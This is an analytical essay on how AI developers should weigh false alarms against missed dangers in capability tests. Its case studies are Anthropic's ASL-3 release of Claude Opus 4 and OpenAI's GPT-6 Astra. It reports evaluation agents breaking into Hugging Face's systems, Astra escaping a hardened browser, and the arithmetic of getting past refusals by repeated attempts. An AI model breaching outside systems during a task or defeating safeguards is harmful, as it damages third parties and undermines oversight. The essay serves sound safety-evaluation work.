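The ratio of 100 is an assumption, but not a far-fetched one. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) wants developers to decide in advance which capabilities, or "tripwires", would require strong and possibly costly protections. He looks for threats with, for example, a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe that does more than $100 billion in damage. Suppose that releasing a model with such a capability and no protections had a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected cost of a miss would be $10 billion, and a ratio of 100 would put the cost of a false alarm at $100 million.

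### Acting on alarms that are mostly false

Suppose 2% of new models are dangerous, and a test sounds an alarm for 95% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Safe | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Share that are dangerous | 16% | 0.1% | 2% |

About five in six alarms are false, but acting on an alarm is still right because a 16% chance of danger is far above the 1% threshold.

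The developer would have been right to take precautions even without the test, since the initial 2% chance of danger is also above 1%. The test is valuable because a model that doesn't set off the alarm has only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, so the developer can leave 88% of the models alone. If a false alarm counts as a loss of one unit and a miss as a loss of 100, taking precautions with every model would lose 9,800 units and never taking them would lose 20,000. Following the alarm would lose 1,980 units, 980 from false alarms and 1,000 from the ten misses.

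### When the answer reverses

With a different cost ratio, the same test can call for a different policy:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cheapest policy with the test | Cheapest policy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5.2 | Never act | Never act |
| 5.2 to 49 | Act after an alarm | Never act |
| 49 to 882 | Act after an alarm | Always act |
| More than 882 | Always act | Always act |

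Whether to act on an alarm also depends on the share of models that are dangerous. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, a model that set off the alarm would have a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. If missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, that chance is slightly too low to justify acting.

Underestimating the ratio leads to the larger loss here. If the true ratio is 100, a developer that believes it is 5 will ignore every alarm and lose 20,000 units, while one that believes it is 1,000 will take precautions with every model and lose 9,800.

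A developer in the bottom row of the table can still make the test useful by loosening the threshold. Suppose the scores of safe and dangerous models follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to allow the 10% false-alarm rate and 95% detection power above. The cheapest threshold then depends on the ratio:

| Cost ratio | False-alarm rate | Detection power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 82% |
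| 100 | 11% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 99.4% |

This is easy with an averaged metric, because the developer can put the threshold anywhere on the scale. An alarm that sounds at the first success already has the lowest possible threshold, so only more attempts or better elicitation can make it catch more.

The ratio also determines whether to wait for confirmation. With the same error rates, the two-stage alarm described earlier would cut false alarms among the 10,000 models from 980 to 98 but raise misses from 10 to about 20. Acting on the first alarm is better than waiting only if the ratio is above about 93. That cutoff rises to about 120 if the developer pools the two results, as it should. These figures leave out any harm done during the wait.

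### Why misses may deserve more weight

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to uplift trials. Behavioral scientists often accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect but only a 5% chance of a false alarm. Vaccaro and her colleagues want to reverse these priorities, because missing a model that helps someone cross a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They recommend recruiting enough participants to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, while keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5%.

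Those numbers make the two mistakes equally likely, so they don't really reverse the priorities. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer could reasonably accept a higher rate of false alarms to get fewer misses.

Vaccaro and colleagues also advise against strict corrections when a study tests many hypotheses. Suppose a developer tests for ten capabilities, and each test has a 5% false alarm rate and 95% power. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests would lower this to about 5%, but it would also reduce each test's power to about 76%. The researchers suggest publishing results with and without the correction. If a study finds no significant effect, they want the developer to test whether the effect is small enough to be harmless before claiming that the model is safe.

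Vaccaro and colleagues use the uplift ratio, U, which divides people's performance with the model by their performance without it. Although U is calculated from averages, a single success with the model makes it infinite if nobody succeeds without the model. They treat an infinite U as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small study the flag could appear by chance, since ten unaided people could all fail even if the true success rate without the model were 20%.

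A late alarm can also be costly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how far AI could advance past a danger threshold before anyone notices. They place all dangers on one scale and define r(u) as the rate at which tests detect danger at level u. If the threshold is y* and the true level has reached y, the chance that no test has revealed the crossing is

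exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y* to y.

In their examples, danger rises from 0 to 10 by one unit per time step, and the threshold is 5. Strong tests have four times the detection rate of weak ones.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
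| Strong up to level 6, very weak above it | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above it | 40% | 1.27 |

The numbers are purely illustrative, and the delays are in units of AI progress rather than months. The average delay is misleading on its own because it leaves out the crossings that nobody detects. That is why it is shorter in the last row than in the second, even though the tests are worse. Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should divide their effort between tests near the current level of capability and tests for more severe dangers.

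The model shows what misses and delays depend on, but it leaves out false alarms. Bova and colleagues assume that tests produce no false positives, so more sensitive tests are always better in their model. The model's estimate of danger is the highest level that any test has detected, which makes it a single-event metric. In practice, one faulty grade on a difficult test could raise the estimate, and the error would be permanent because the estimate never falls.

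### What false alarms cost

The protections that follow an alarm have drawbacks even when the alarm is correct, and a false alarm imposes them unnecessarily. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the task stops for customers who use the model through OpenAI's API. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI also says that pausing work on its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and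 it argues that common standards, with limits based partly on perplexity, would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

False alarms could do more harm by damaging the alarm's credibility than through their direct expense. In the example of 10,000 models, staff who see that five in six alarms are false may start to ignore them. If they ignored 43% of alarms at random, the total cost would rise from 1,980 to about 9,800 units, as much as taking precautions with every model without testing any. At a ratio of 100, the two-stage alarm has a slightly higher calculated cost, but about 65% of its alarms are genuine, so staff might take it more seriously. How quickly staff at AI companies lose trust in alarms is an empirical question, but I expect it to depend a lot on how much work each alarm creates.

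Pressure to raise the threshold is another risk. Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to effective testing, where a company facing a tight deadline dismisses the first warnings as false positives and then tries to justify the dismissal, perhaps by designing new tests for that purpose. The incentive is strong because a developer bears the losses from its own false alarms, while most of the harm from a miss falls on other people. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm but the developer would bear only 4% of that harm, a miss is only 4 times as bad as a false alarm for the developer, and ignoring every alarm becomes the policy that minimizes its own losses.

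Dropping an alarm can also be reasonable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, describes a programming test meant to rule out the ability to do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 runs and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, both above the 20% threshold. Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling the ability out. On another test of the same ability, the models solved an average of 16.6 and 15.4 of 42 problems, below the 50% threshold. An alarm that sounds for every new model isn't useful, but a developer that retires one should have a harder test ready to replace it.

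### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger protections of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, although it had not established that the model needed them. The standard is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. It includes classifiers that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and security measures against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's policy required these protections for any model that reached the threshold and any model the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. Doubt was therefore enough to require the protections, which is the right choice under the cost rule when a missed danger would do much more harm than a false alarm.

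The biological tests used several kinds of metric:

| Test | Metric | Threshold | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Ratio of average scores with and without the model | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant extra risk from 5 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1 | Best of five attempts | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | pass@5 | Same as task 1 | 72% |
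| Evading DNA screening | Complete success for at least one pathogen | One success | None |
| Weapons knowledge | Questions answered at least as well as experts | More than 80% of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Expert red-teaming | Written assessment | None | Substantially higher risk in some areas |

The metrics gave Anthropic reasons for concern, but no single threshold explains the decision, which also required judgement. The planning trial's result of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. One virology result was above the upper threshold, and the other was in the middle zone that called for more evaluation. The single-event alarm for DNA screening did not go off. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also reports that some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested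 before.

Anthropic was right not to rely on the ratio of 2.53. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, and the average scores were 25% ± 13% without a model and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4. If the ± figures are 95% margins, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.4 to 4.4. If they are standard deviations among participants, it would take more than 300 people per group to show that a ratio of 2.53 is really below 2.8 at the error rates Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The trial could have reassured Anthropic, but it could not have shown a fivefold uplift, which was the upper threshold. With an average of 25% in the control group, even perfect plans from everyone using Opus 4 would have given a ratio of only 4.

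The choice between single-event and averaged metrics also mattered. If each attempt at virology task 2 had the same chance of success, a pass@5 of 72% would correspond to a mean of about 22%, well below the 50% threshold for ruling out ASL-3. On a creative biology test, Opus 4's mean score was 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the mean for that test because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was correct. A novice with five virology protocols might have the same problem. Pass@5 is still defensible for ruling out a danger, since it is more likely to exaggerate the model's usefulness than to understate it.

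The creative biology test had no clear threshold, so Anthropic compared Opus 4 with the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 0.41. It treated the similar scores as only weak evidence of safety, because a series of small gains can cross an important threshold unnoticed. Any alarm that compares each model only with its predecessor has this problem. Ten successive gains of 4 points, 40 in total, might never trigger it.

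Developers had a lot of discretion when a model scored between the thresholds. Sonnet 4 was also in this range, with 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, and Anthropic released it under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. That was reasonable, since its uplift ratio was only 1.70 and the expert testers were less worried, but a stricter company could have decided the opposite from the same numbers.

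A false alarm on Opus 4 would have had relatively minor consequences, because Anthropic could return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold, and it expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs. The company also wanted practice with the new protections before they became essential. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional".

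### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, the uncertainty had become a lasting problem. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its explanation of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models pass most of the quick biological tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

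The quick tests in the earlier example were worth running because some models didn't set off the alarm, which no longer happens. If every new model sets it off, the chance that a model is dangerous is the same after an alarm as it was before the test.

Anthropic says that its uncertainty also leaves it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. A 16% chance of danger can justify a company's own safeguards, especially if it can remove them later. A government is much less likely to restrict a whole industry on that basis, because a mistake would do far more harm. Whether an alarm is strong enough therefore depends on the decision, which is also part of the appeal of intermediate warning levels tied to milder measures.

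### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI responded to Astra in two steps. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

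On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level. It based this conclusion on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. The announcement gives no score or numerical threshold. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

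On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

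The benchmark averages improved greatly, but the individual successes are better evidence for the Critical level, because they are examples of what the definition describes. One working attack of this kind is hard to explain as luck. But the definition requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI does not say how many. Concluding from a few successes that Astra could do the same elsewhere was a judgement, though a cautious one.

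OpenAI had already acted on the weaker evidence, so the 25 days between the announcements did little harm to the response. A developer with a two-stage alarm should act on weaker evidence when missing a real danger would do serious harm.

A real incident prompted some of the most expensive measures. In July, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, so the change can't be credited to the metrics alone.

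OpenAI released Astra despite the Critical designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days after the designation, with stronger protections, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. The decision also depended on a judgement that the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 30 times would have a 93% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has other layers of protection for this reason, including classifiers and monitoring.

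By November, OpenAI had accepted more delay. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra and now requires a safety review before each new stage of a model's development or deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

### Alert thresholds and the hardest feasible tests

Google puts its alert thresholds below the critical levels so that it has time to respond. Lower thresholds can also reduce the chance of never noticing a crossing. In an example from Bova and colleagues' model, with weak tests up to level 6 and very weak ones above it, that chance is 15% with a threshold of 3, 41% with a threshold of 5, and 82% with a threshold of 8. A lower threshold also produces more alarms for models that are not yet dangerous, but the study and response plan that follow are a much smaller burden than withholding a model.

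Google's framework also relies heavily on judgement to decide whether a model has reached an alert threshold and whether to move the threshold afterwards. Moving it makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company under commercial pressure could also do so to justify ignoring a real alarm. Committing to move the threshold only after the model has failed a harder test would reduce that risk.

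Karnofsky introduced a design of this kind in 2024. He pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run and use for important decisions. For chemical and biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Developers would then design tests that are easier to run, chosen so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. These tests can rule out a danger, and developers would use the limit eval for models that pass them.

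Anthropic's categories are similar. Its "rule-out" tests are meant to show that a model is below a threshold, while its "rule-in" tests require consistent success on harder tasks and usually involve trials with people. The main weakness of this approach, as the laboratory trial shows, is that the hardest tests may take longer than the time between model releases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using results from older models to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying.

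Both proposals depend on knowing how well the cheap tests predict the results of the expensive ones. The 95% detection power in the worked example was assumed. A developer can estimate the real figure only by running both kinds of test on the same models, including some that the cheap tests clear.
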